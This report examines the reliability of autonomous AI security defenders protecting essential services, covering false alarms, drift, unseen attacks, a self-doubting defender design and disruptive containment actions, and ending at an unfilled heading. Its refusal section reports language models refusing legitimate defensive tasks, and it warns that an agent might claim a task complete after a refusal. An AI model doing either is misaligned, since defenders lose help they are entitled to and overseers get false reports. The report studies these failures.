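# Reliability and failure risks of autonomous AI security systems guarding essential public services

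## What an AI defender does and what it protects

An AI defender is a security system that uses machine learning or a language model to detect attacks on computers and networks, and that can respond automatically to what it detects. Firewalls and antivirus programs have blocked traffic and files automatically for decades, but mostly by following rules that people wrote. An AI defender relies on patterns that a model has learned from data, so it can detect attacks that no rule covers, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Hospitals, utilities, banks, telephone networks and railways increasingly use such systems. Many of the services they run are essential, meaning that an interruption would endanger life, safety or the basic functioning of society. An AI defender protecting one of these services can shut down parts of it.

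### From a login to a locked account

The defender collects signals, reaches a verdict, chooses an action and carries it out. In an invented case at a water company, someone logs in to a maintenance contractor's account at 2:40 one morning from a country where it has never been used.

First, the defender gathers the traces. The company's identity system supplies the login record, the remote-access gateway supplies the foreign address, and a monitoring program on a server shows that the account has just opened the pump schedules. Second, a model compares these traces with the account's past behaviour and produces a score, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above the company's threshold of 0.90, so the defender classifies the activity as an attack. Third, the defender chooses whether to alert the night shift, ask for a second proof of identity, end the session, disable the account or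 cut the server off from the network. The last two are forms of containment, which means cutting off a device, account or network segment to stop an attack from spreading. In this case, the defender chooses to disable the account. Fourth, it sends a command to the directory that holds the company's accounts, and a moment later the contractor cannot log in anywhere.

Suppose the login was genuine. The contractor was on holiday and logged in because the control room had phoned about a tripped pump. The score was reasonable given the odd signals, but the defender has now locked out the only person who could restart the pump. If it had asked for a second proof of identity instead, the same wrong verdict would have delayed the contractor by half a minute. A wrong verdict does harm only through the action that follows it, and the amount of harm depends mostly on which action the defender takes.

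In defenders built on language models, the chain tends to become a loop. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on "agents", which are language models that plan, use software tools and adjust to the results. It describes eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection, after which the agent may start again. An agent that saw the contractor's login might fetch the account's history and look at other machines the account had touched before reaching a verdict. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) notes that older monitoring checks fixed streams of data against fixed thresholds. An agent can widen its own search, which might well have turned up the phone call from the control room, but this also gives an auditor a longer and less predictable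 trail to follow.

### Degrees of autonomy

How much an AI defender does without a person depends more on its permissions than on its model. Shahriar and colleagues sort systems into four levels. A Level 0 system only makes recommendations. A Level 1 system is a "copilot" that assists a human operator. A Level 2 system does some of the work itself but needs approval at critical points, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. A Level 3 system plans and acts from end to end with little or no human intervention. The same language model can be used in a Level 1 and a Level 3 system, and the only difference may be whether someone has to approve an action first.

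Darktrace's *To be XOR not to be*, a security vendor's account of an attack on one of its customers, illustrates how similar two of these settings can be. The customer ran the product in "human confirmation mode", and the attack continued. Darktrace says that with full authority, the product would have blocked all outgoing connections from the infected device for an hour, starting when the device downloaded a suspicious archive file. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and Darktrace has an obvious interest in making it. The block is still a useful example of a modest autonomous action, since it would have affected only one device's outgoing connections and expired by itself.

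Besides whether a person must approve an action, it matters how much disruption the action causes and how easily someone can undo it. Disabling the contractor's account is quick to reverse if somebody on the night shift notices and has permission to restore it. Isolating the server that controls the pumps is harder to reverse because the water keeps moving while the link is down. In practice, autonomy therefore ranges from giving advice, through taking actions that people can easily undo, to taking high-impact actions without approval.

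Lazer and colleagues rank systems by capability on a five-level scale, from giving single fixed answers to planning and learning continuously, and rate the security risk as higher at each level. This ranking can be misleading for an essential service, where a mediocre model with permission to isolate a control server is more dangerous than a brilliant one that can only write reports.

### Office IT and operational technology

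A water company has two kinds of computer network. One is ordinary office IT, which carries email, billing and personnel files. The other is operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic unit of OT as a control loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator such as a valve or a motor changes the process. Some loops repeat every few milliseconds and others every few minutes, for as long as the process runs.

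Engineers commonly picture operational technology (OT) and business IT as a stack, called the Purdue model, with the machinery at the bottom and the business systems at the top. The table follows the version in the December 2025 guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies.

| Level | What sits there | Typical uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Supplying data to train models |
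| 1 | Local controllers that run one machine or line | Small models that spot anomalies or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | Screens and servers from which operators supervise one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, with its historical records | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Threat detection, behaviour analysis, autonomous defence of IT and OT |

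The bottom row matters most here. Autonomous defence sits at the top of the stack, among the business systems, yet its remit covers the machinery below. A defender that knows an account only as a row in a directory may have no idea that the account's owner restarts pumps. (The model fits a waterworks or a power grid better than a bank or a hospital ward, where a good deal of the essential service runs on what looks like office IT.)

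Office security teams worry first about secrecy and data integrity. If a laptop looks infected, they take it off the network, and its owner loses an afternoon. For operational technology (OT), NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second. Even a momentary stop may be unacceptable. Operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, and rebooting, the standard office remedy, may be out of the question. Stopping a pump at the wrong moment can leave a district without water, a much greater harm than letting a spy learn the pump's speed. NIST applies the same ranking to the security measures themselves: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." It also wants strict access control that never gets in the way of an operator at the controls, a requirement the invented defender failed to meet.

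A failure in one service can spread to others. In a hypothetical example from NIST, the microwave radio network that carries a power company's control signals fails. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance sets off a blackout that affects refineries, water treatment works and pipelines. Containment deliberately cuts communication links, so cutting the wrong one could in principle start the same sequence, although NIST does not draw that conclusion.

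The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline in the United States is a real but milder example of the link between office and plant. Ransomware, which encrypts data and demands payment, hit the company's IT systems. According to the trade site CybersecAsia, the operators themselves halted the pipeline as a precaution while they assessed whether the attack could spread to the controls. The interruption came from a defensive act, although people made the decision and no AI defender took part.

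### Two kinds of wrong verdict, and no verdict at all

The contractor's lockout began with a false positive, harmless activity that the defender classified as an attack. The opposite error is a false negative, an attack that the defender classifies as harmless or does not detect. If a thief had been using the contractor's password and the model had scored the login at 0.85, below the threshold, the thief would have continued reading the pump schedules. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would catch that thief but lock out more contractors, because reducing one type of error increases the other.

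A defender can also stop working if it crashes, loses its supply of data or receives a faulty update. Depending on the design, traffic then flows unchecked or stops. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI may gradually lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They would then be less able to cope with an AI outage than they were before they had the AI.

### The argument from speed

Despite these risks, a defender may need to act alone because attackers have become very fast, and a person who must read an alert, understand it and get permission may respond only after the damage is done. The usual measure of attackers' speed is breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first foothold on one machine and the move to a second. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The average in its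 2018 report was 1 hour 58 minutes.

AI agents used by attackers push this further. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, reports that CrowdStrike traced a campaign against at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. At one of them, an access control blocked the attacker's agent, which switched tactics within 29 seconds. After another 17 minutes, it had five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour, while agents issue about 1,500. Amazon's security chief described an agent that completed an attack on a decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

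Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell defences or cloud services. They vary widely, and some are records rather than averages. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a case from Unit 42, the research arm of another vendor, in which agents helped an intruder through an entire corporate breach in just under ten hours. That speed is alarming because such work used to take weeks, but it still leaves time for night-shift staff to phone someone.

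Better evidence comes from a victim with nothing to sell. In September 2026 attackers used two previously unknown flaws to enter the helpdesk system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation that reports security holes. Full control of that system took them seconds, DIVD said, because AI agents were doing the work, as Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, reports. DIVD also published its own response times, which Columbus lists: 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response, and nine more hours to contain it. (Columbus dates the attack to 21 September and Muncaster dates the first suspicious activity to 24 September, so it is not quite clear what the 19 minutes count from.)

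By those figures, detection was quick, but more than a day passed between detecting the attack and stopping it. An AI defender with authority over the helpdesk server could have closed most of that gap, but perhaps so could one on-call volunteer with permission to unplug the server. Muncaster quotes a consultant who says organisations should decide in advance who may order containment. DIVD also credits network segmentation, which divides a network into isolated parts, with keeping the attackers from going deeper. The segmentation was in place before the attack and required no decision during it.

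The argument from speed is good, but it supports less than its advocates sometimes claim. It shows that some first action has to come within seconds or minutes. Briefly blocking one device meets that need and gives people time to decide what else to do. These times were also measured on IT networks, so they are weak evidence of how fast a defender needs to act on a pump controller, where a hasty stop may do more harm than the intruder.

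### How far autonomy has gone

Researchers have given attacking agents far more freedom than defending ones. Shahriar and colleagues rated 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems on their four levels of autonomy. Of the offensive systems, 39 reached Level 3, full autonomy, and none were at Level 0. Only five of the defensive systems reached Level 3, while ten were at Level 2, fifteen at Level 1 and five at Level 0. Some form of human approval was kept in 85.7 per cent of the defensive systems, compared with 17 per cent of the offensive ones.

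The gap looks smaller when systems are judged on whether they can execute anything by themselves. All of the offensive systems could, as could 85.7 per cent of the defensive ones. The defensive figure overstates their autonomy, because it includes every copilot at Level 1 and, according to the survey, defensive systems mostly execute low-risk tasks such as sorting alerts. One of the few defenders the survey names at Level 3 works on threat intelligence, and digesting reports about attackers is very different from disconnecting machines. Across the literature, 27 papers deal with detection and only six with response. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the scarcity of autonomous response to the operational consequences of quarantining a computer or cutting a connection, and they regard the caution as deliberate. An attacking agent in a sandbox can cause damage without such consequences.

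These counts cover research systems built on language models, not the products that hospitals and utilities have installed. Commercial products that use older kinds of machine learning already act on their own in some settings. Examples include Darktrace's timed block and Microsoft's automatic containment of accounts and devices. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how many autonomous actions take place on real networks each day, though it is a fair guide to how cautious the designers of the newest defenders are.

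### Where the evidence comes from

There are few well-documented cases of an AI defender alone taking down an essential service. Most knowledge of this danger comes from related kinds of evidence, each with its own gaps.

Laboratory tests are the most common kind of evidence. Researchers give a model recorded attacks to classify, or run it in a cyber range, a replica network built for staging attacks. They can count every error, but no real patients or equipment depend on the outcome. The work that Shahriar and colleagues review includes benchmarks, tabletop exercises in which teams of agents talk through an incident, and a study of a working security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks. Language models served mostly as assistants in that study, so even the field evidence is of little use for judging machines that act alone.

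Failures of conventional security tools provide some of the missing evidence about AI defenders. When an ordinary antivirus product quarantines a vital file, or a faulty update crashes the computers it was supposed to protect, services stop, and investigators can trace how. An AI defender also chooses and carries out actions, and it receives updates in the same way. These cases are therefore useful evidence of what a failure can do, but they provide almost no evidence of how often a learned model reaches a wrong verdict. A few incidents involve machine learning, but the account often comes from the vendor or the customer and rarely separates the model's error from the effects of its configuration.

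Forecasts are weaker still. Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), a February press release from the consultancy, predicts that shutdown by 2028. It gives no method or probability, an omission that CybersecAsia also criticised. The prediction covers AI in all kinds of physical systems, and Gartner's main example is a power-grid balancing model that mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. Such a failure is plausible, but it involves an AI that controls the grid, not one that defends it.

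## How the defender misjudges: false alarms, missed attacks and refusals

The defender at the invented water company locked out a contractor because one login scored above a threshold. How often such a verdict is correct depends partly on the model but even more on how rare attacks are, so a very accurate model can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. The evidence for this comes from arithmetic and laboratory tests on recorded attacks, with hardly any from defenders at work in a hospital or a utility.

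### Why most alarms are false

The base rate, b, is the share of all observed events that really are attacks. The detection rate, r, which researchers also call recall, is the share of attacks that the defender catches. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake. Precision, the share of the defender's attack verdicts that are correct, follows from Bayes' rule:

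precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The first bracket counts the attacks that set off an alarm, and the second counts everything that sets off an alarm, harmless or not.

Suppose a utility's systems record 10 million events a day and 10 of them are attacks, a base rate of one in a million. The defender detects 99 per cent of attacks and flags 0.01 per cent of harmless events. On an average day it catches 9.9 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision is 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9, or just under 1 per cent.

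Even catching all ten attacks would still leave precision at about 1 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would increase it to 9 per cent. To reach 99 per cent precision, the defender could raise only one false alarm for every 99 correct ones. Here that means one false alarm every ten days, or a false-positive rate of about one in 100 million.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Attacks caught a day | Precision |
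|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 9.9 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.9 | 99% |

The classic account of this problem is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which applies Bayes' rule to security alarms. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small office network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the system detected every trace, only 66 per cent of alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, and about 2 per cent at a rate of one in 1,000. He assumed these inputs rather than measuring them, but on any network where attacks are a tiny fraction of events, even a low false-positive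 rate can make most alarms false.

Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person would tolerate. He found no experiments in computer security, so he drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. This is a serious weakness in a defender that only raises alerts, because people start to ignore the real ones, but their distrust also protects the service from the false ones. An AI defender with authority to act lacks this protection, and in the example above it could lock a thousand accounts a day.

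The example is harsh in one respect, because a sensible defender does not act on single events. It can group related events into one case and wait for a second signal. If two independent checks each have a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, both will be wrong about the same harmless event only once in 100 million, which is the rate needed for 99 per cent precision. Microsoft presumably does something similar to achieve the 99 per cent precision it reports for its automatic containment. But this calculation holds only if the checks are independent. The contractor's foreign address and odd login hour looked like two warnings, but one holiday and one phone call explained them both.

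### Moving the threshold

Lowering the alert threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, because the scores of harmless events and attacks overlap. A contractor logging in on holiday and a thief using his password leave similar traces, so any threshold will misclassify some cases. Only better information, such as a record that the control room phoned the contractor, can reduce both errors at once.

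When attacks are rare, catching a few more of them can mean many more false alarms. Suppose the utility lowers its threshold so that detection rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent while the false-positive rate doubles to 0.02 per cent. It would catch about one more attack every eleven days but raise 1,000 more false alarms every day. That might still be worthwhile if a missed attack could destroy a turbine and a false alarm takes an analyst ten seconds to dismiss, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

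*Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* (2026) argues for accepting many false alarms to miss fewer attacks, because a missed attack on operational technology can damage equipment or set off failures elsewhere. Its detector watches Modbus, a protocol that industrial controllers use to exchange readings and commands. In tests it caught six types of attack more than 94 per cent of the time, but only 7.9 per cent of replayed messages and 3.3 per cent of messages with a falsified length. It also flagged 5.9 per cent of normal traffic, or roughly 63,000 of about 1.07 million samples.

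The argument is reasonable for the paper's intended use, a first-stage filter whose output goes to further checks. It doesn't apply to a defender that isolates whatever it flags. Each false alarm would then itself disrupt operations, and 63,000 of them would probably do more damage than the replayed messages.

### What an average conceals

An accurate precision figure for a whole company can still mislead the people who run its pumps. Suppose the defender issues 1,000 attack verdicts in a year. Of these, 990 concern office computers, and 985 of those are correct. The other ten concern the servers that control the pumps, and five of those are correct. Overall precision is 99 per cent, but it is 50 per cent on the pump servers, which are critical assets because the essential service depends on them.

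There are two good reasons to expect a gap in this direction. Critical assets often sit behind extra barriers, so fewer attacks reach them and the base rate of attacks is lower. They are also few in number and each behaves differently, so a model has less normal behaviour to learn from. The company might not discover the gap for years, because ten verdicts are too few to measure precision with any confidence.

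Researchers are still studying whether a detector trained on one host can be installed on others, which would save operators a good deal of money. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) examines this question for detectors that trace how programs and files affect one another. It also identifies hosts whose legitimate activity changes constantly as a likely source of false positives.

Published tests have the same problem with averages, which they mostly take over types of attack. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes models trained on ordinary network attacks, with two families left out. The models detected none of the 159 flows (summaries of individual network connections) from those families. Their overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed above 0.97 because 99.9 per cent of the test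 traffic was harmless and the models mostly classified it correctly.

*Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) reports a similar drop on data from a water-treatment testbed. A model's F1 score was 85 per cent when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation, but 38 per cent when it also had to identify the kind of behaviour involved. Some of that drop reflects the harder task. Still, a defender that can detect a problem but not identify its type has little basis for choosing between ending a session and isolating a server.

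### Drift and unusual but legitimate work

A model learns what is normal from a particular period, but the utility later changes, for example by buying new pumps, moving its accounts to another provider or hiring a contractor in a different country. Drift is the loss of accuracy that results as the protected system diverges from the model's training data.

Other legitimate activity is unusual but temporary. During yearly maintenance, an engineer may plug in an unfamiliar laptop, stop a controller and load a new program, all with the same commands an attacker would use. A migration may copy a million files to a new address over one weekend, which looks a lot like theft. In a flood, staff log in from home at night, override normal settings and start standby pumps that have been idle for months.

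Retraining can correct drift, but it does little for events that occur once a year or once a decade. Telling the defender about planned work helps with maintenance and migrations, but not with emergencies, which can't be scheduled. Emergencies also concentrate false alarms on the most important accounts and machines when the service has the least slack, so the yearly average might look tolerable even if the false alarms on one night did serious harm.

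A detector's false alarm rate can rise within days. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) set the thresholds of three detectors on earlier general network traffic so that each would flag 1 per cent of harmless flows. On later traffic from the same five-day collection, they flagged 1.4 to 1.6 per cent. At 10 million harmless flows a day, that increase would mean 40,000 to 60,000 more false alarms daily.

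Industrial research offers little evidence about longer periods. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for testing industrial defences, reports that most evaluations split a single dataset once into training and test portions. None of the work it surveys tests a detector on a continuous stream of data resembling real operation, so the results can't show whether a threshold stays valid as conditions change.

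Frequent retraining is also risky. Axelsson noted that an attacker could gradually teach a self-learning detector to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. *How Far Should We Need to Go* points out that some attackers are already inside the network before anyone installs the detector. Their activity then becomes part of what the model learns as normal, even if they make no attempt to train it.

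### Attacks absent from training

The main attraction of a learned detector is that it might catch an attack nobody has described before. For years the usual tests did not check this. Researchers shuffled a dataset, trained on 80 per cent of it and tested on the rest, so every type of attack in the test had also appeared in training. Detection rates above 99 per cent were common in these tests.

In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested whether three published detectors could recognise categories of attack missing from their training data. They used a dataset from a small gas-pipeline control system, with 35 attack types in seven categories, and removed one category at a time from the training data. One detector, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught 97.8 per cent of malicious parameter commands after training on them, but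 only 2.2 per cent without that training. A neural network's detection of malicious state commands, which switch equipment into a different mode, likewise fell from 90.3 to 6.3 per cent.

Both of those detectors still caught almost all attacks in one unseen category, malicious function codes. Results for individual attacks suggest that detection depended on how abnormal the data looked. When an attacker injected absurd pressure readings, such as zero or a 32-digit number, the detectors caught the attack even though it was new to them. They did much worse when the false readings stayed mostly within the normal range. Kus and colleagues concluded that the detectors behaved more like lists of known attacks than like models of normal operation. Precision hardly changed throughout, so a utility that tracked only the share of its alarms that were real would not have noticed the missed attacks.

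Zaro's 2026 experiments on office-style network traffic found much the same weakness. He trained four detectors on all but one family of attacks, repeating this for six families and allowing each detector a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Every detector caught at least 99.9 per cent of familiar attacks. The average for unseen families fell to 76.2 per cent for a random forest, 40.2 per cent for another tree-based method, and 25.8 and 22.8 per cent for two neural networks. The tree-based methods did better on a second dataset, but the one neural network he retested caught only 28.5 per cent.

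Detection rates also depended on chance. Zaro trained each detector five times on different random samples of the same data. One neural network caught 88.2 per cent of an unseen botnet's traffic after one run and none of it after the other four, although the botnet test had only 221 flows per run, so the exact figures mean little. The random forest caught between about 23 and 85 per cent of unseen port scans, in which an intruder probes for open services, depending on the run. Two defenders with the same design and training source could therefore differ greatly in what they miss.

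These two studies use different data and different error limits, so they cannot be read as a trend. They do show that the problem Kus and colleagues found in 2022 persists and extends beyond gas pipelines.

### Learning only what is normal

An obvious remedy is to train a detector on normal operation alone, so that it flags any departure from it. Industrial systems should suit this approach because their traffic is much more regular than an office's. Sen, Bader and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Data4Cyber* on a laboratory power system with solar generation, a battery and controllable loads. They recorded one run of normal operation and six attack scenarios, then tried twelve detectors. Seven learned only from the normal run, and five from labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks, with whole blocks of time held back for testing.

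| Detector | Trained on | Attack seconds caught | Harmless seconds flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExistsIDS | Normal only | 99.9% | 63.0% | 0.827 |
| Isolation Forest | Normal only | 36.9% | 10.1% | 0.514 |
| GeCo | Normal only | 52.2% | 11.1% | 0.654 |
| Naive Bayes | Normal and attacks | 78.9% | 48.1% | 0.813 |
| Support vector machine | Normal and attacks | 82.4% | 98.5% | 0.772 |

ExistsIDS caught nearly everything because its alarm was on most of the time, which Sen and colleagues call alarm saturation. Two other detectors trained on normal data did the same. The support vector machine flagged harmless seconds more often than attack seconds. GeCo, the only detector designed around the physical process, struck the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, but it missed nearly half of the attack seconds. At its false-positive rate, a day of normal operation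 would include about two hours and forty minutes of false alarms.

The F1 column would mislead a buyer. About 60 per cent of the recorded seconds belong to attacks, so an alarm that never switched off would score roughly 0.75, well above GeCo. This is the base-rate problem again, built into the test data. Other benchmarks have the same problem. *Jev-IDS* (2026), for example, evaluates detectors on 2,000 network flows, of which 1,126 are attacks. Such a mixture is fine for counting missed attacks, but precision or F1 measured on it is almost no guide to performance at a utility where one event in a million is hostile.

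One attack in the power-system test was especially hard to detect. The attacker falsified the electricity price, and the control system responded as designed by changing how it charged the battery. No command looked forged, so a detector would have needed information about how the price should affect the battery. Each recording lasts only thirty minutes, and the recordings contain no nights, seasons or storms.

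Tests on simulated plants can overstate how well detectors work. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared eleven detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. He set the permitted false-positive rate in advance, at 0.1 per cent for the simulator results he highlights. On the simulator, the classical statistical detectors caught six of seven kinds of disturbance every time. On the real facility's data, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural networks performed worst. Some of the drop may be due to differences between the two processes rather than to the change from simulated to real data.

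### C-MADF, a defender designed to doubt itself

Besides improving detectors, designers can respond to false alarms by making it harder for the system to act on a suspicion. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) takes this approach with the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF).

C-MADF first analyses past records to estimate which events cause which others, so that it can discount signals that only occur together. It uses these estimates to build a map of permitted investigation steps, which requires the system to gather evidence in stages between a first alert and cutting off a machine. At each stage, two trained decision-makers choose among the permitted steps. The "Blue Team" earns rewards mainly for stopping threats, and the "Red Team" mainly for blocking disruptive actions that lack evidence.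 In security the red team usually plays the attacker, but here it is an internal sceptic. If the two disagree too strongly, or if a separate score for how clear and well supported the decision is falls too low, the case goes to a person.

Zhang and colleagues compared C-MADF with three recent detectors on CICIoT2023, a public collection of attacks on internet-connected devices. Two of the baselines, DUGAT-LSTM and BiLSTM IDS, are neural networks that read events in sequence, and the third, Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost, combines decision trees. All four systems used the same features and division of the data. C-MADF wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless cases, compared with 11.2 per cent for DUGAT-LSTM, 9.7 per cent for BiLSTM IDS and 8.4 per cent for Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost. It also caught 96.1 per cent of attacks, compared with 94.1 per cent for the best baseline.

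Removing parts of the system raised its false-positive rate sharply: to 59.4 per cent without the causal model, 25.1 per cent without the Blue Team and 21.2 per cent without the sceptical Red Team. The Blue Team result is puzzling, because removing it left the Red Team in charge. Zhang and colleagues say the Blue Team maintains sensitivity to attacks, yet detection rose slightly without it. The parts evidently depend on one another, but the paper does not fully explain how.

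C-MADF's reported precision of 99.7 per cent needs the most careful interpretation, because precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data. Combined with the other figures, it implies that about 85 per cent of the test cases were attacks. If one case in a thousand were an attack, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 5 per cent. At one in a million, there would be nearly 19,000 false alarms for each correct alarm. C-MADF does improve on the baselines on this dataset, but a false-positive rate of 1.8 per cent is still far too high for a defender that acts alone on everything it sees.

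The researchers say that a single benchmark can't establish that C-MADF is dependable, and they do not regard the results as evidence that it is ready for deployment. The data came from a laboratory, and the system has not been tested on live traffic or with working analysts. Poisoned or outdated records could distort the causal model, and the Red and Blue Teams might share a blind spot. People drew up the stages of investigation in advance, so an unforeseen kind of attack may not fit them. To limit drift, the researchers propose re-estimating the causal model weekly for stable OT networks and daily for office IT, with a trial run before each new version takes effect. The experiment scored verdicts on recorded data, so it did not directly measure how much disruption C-MADF would cause.

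### When the model refuses to help

Defenders built on language models can also fail by refusing defensive tasks. Developers train these models to refuse requests that might help an attacker, but legitimate defenders often have to ask about the same things. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams protect live systems against professional attackers, and counted 291 refusals (12.2 per cent).

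| Defensive task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the others. They also refused more often when a prompt said that the work was authorised, at 21.8 per cent compared with 11.6 per cent without such a statement. People may be more likely to mention permission when a request is already delicate, but refusals still fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent when the researchers rewrote the prompts to remove the statement and kept the technical request. The models may have learned to distrust claims of permission because attackers often make them.

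The reported refusal rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. When they checked it against human judgement on 200 responses, the program classified half as refusals, while the human reviewers classified 35 per cent that way. Some requests were also less plainly defensive than the study suggests. One asked for a tool to try default passwords on every web application on a network, and a cautious human expert might have hesitated over that too.

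When a model refuses a request, an autonomous defender may have no person available to rephrase it, try another model or do the work by hand, as a student could. Campbell and colleagues warn that the defender could leave a system exposed while reporting that the task is complete. The chance of meeting a refusal could also grow when a response has several steps. If incident response, malware analysis and system hardening were each refused at the rates in the table, and the refusals were independent, about 70 per cent of responses involving all three would meet at least one refusal.

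That is a rough illustration, and the study did not test autonomous agents. Developers could program an agent to rephrase a refused request, switch to another model or call a person. But each of these takes time, and the argument for autonomy is that an agent can act within seconds or minutes. An agent's standing instructions may also include a statement that it has permission to analyse attacks, and such statements were associated with more refusals in the competition.

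Of the three 2024 models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6 per cent. All three are now several generations old, and developers have since changed their safety training. The results do not show whether newer models refuse more or less often, so an operator would have to test its chosen model with the instructions and tasks the model will have in service.

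## How a wrong action interrupts a service

The false verdict on the water contractor's login could have had any effect from a single alert on an analyst's screen to locking out everyone who works remotely. The evidence on what such mistakes disrupt includes a vendor's account of one successful isolation, an experiment on a replica network and a laboratory demonstration. There have also been failures of automated protection, but nobody has shown that a learned model was at fault in them.

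### Six actions, from an alert to a new policy

The table lists the usual actions roughly in order of reach.

| Action | What a mistaken use breaks | How easily people can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Nothing directly, though it takes up an analyst's time | Dismiss the alert |
| Slow traffic | Legitimate users wait or get errors | Lift the limit, once somebody notices it |
| Block an address | Everyone who shares the address loses access | Delete the block, once somebody reports it |
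| Isolate a device | Everything the device does over the network | One command if the device still responds, otherwise a visit |
| Disable an account | Everything its owner, or a program, does with it on any machine | One command from an administrator who can still log in |
| Change policy for a whole organisation | Any work that depended on the old policy | Restore the old policy on every machine that received the new one |

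The order has exceptions. Isolating one laptop affects one person, but isolating the server that checks everybody's password can stop a whole company.

A mistaken limit on traffic can last a long time because the service still works for most people. In January 2026, GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* described how the software-hosting company had added emergency rules during past abuse and left them in place. As a result, some people who browsed the site without logging in got "Too many requests" errors. The rules blocked every request that matched both a technical fingerprint associated with abuse and certain patterns of use, which was 0.5 to 0.9 per cent of the requests with a matching fingerprint. GitHub cleaned up the rules after users complained. People had written these rules, but a limit that an AI defender imposes during an attack would cause the same trouble unless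 it expired or somebody remembered to remove it.

Blocking an internet address once usually affected one computer or office, but many networks now put their customers behind shared addresses. Giotsas and Fayed warn in *One IP address, many users* (Cloudflare, 2025) that a single address may represent hundreds or even thousands of users. If an attacker probes a hospital's booking site from a mobile network and the defender blocks the address, every patient who shares it loses access to the site. The block is quick to remove, but the patients who could report the problem may be unable to open the page with the hospital's contact details.

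A disabled account stops its owner from working on any machine. In April 2025, a new feature in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, wrongly flagged accounts at many organisations as high risk and locked their owners out. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that Microsoft blamed an internal error in logging tokens, the digital passes that keep a user logged in. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator who was locked out reports that the feature had appeared in the organisation's system that morning, apparently because Microsoft had switched it on. Microsoft's explanation suggests that the cause was bad data rather than a model's bad judgement, but either would have locked users out.

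A narrower action can sometimes stop the same attack. Microsoft's security software can disable a user's account, but it can also "contain" the user. Microsoft says protected machines then refuse the user's connections, while the account stays active in the directory. Other automation can interfere with the defender. Microsoft warns that a program meant to give every current employee a working account may reactivate one that the defender has just disabled during a real attack.

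Policy changes have the widest reach. Suppose the water company's defender treats the contractor's login as part of a larger campaign and bans all logins from abroad. This stops any other thief abroad from using a stolen password, but it also locks out the foreign firm that maintains the pump software and any engineers travelling abroad, possibly including the person with authority to restore the old policy.

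### 128 seconds at QNET

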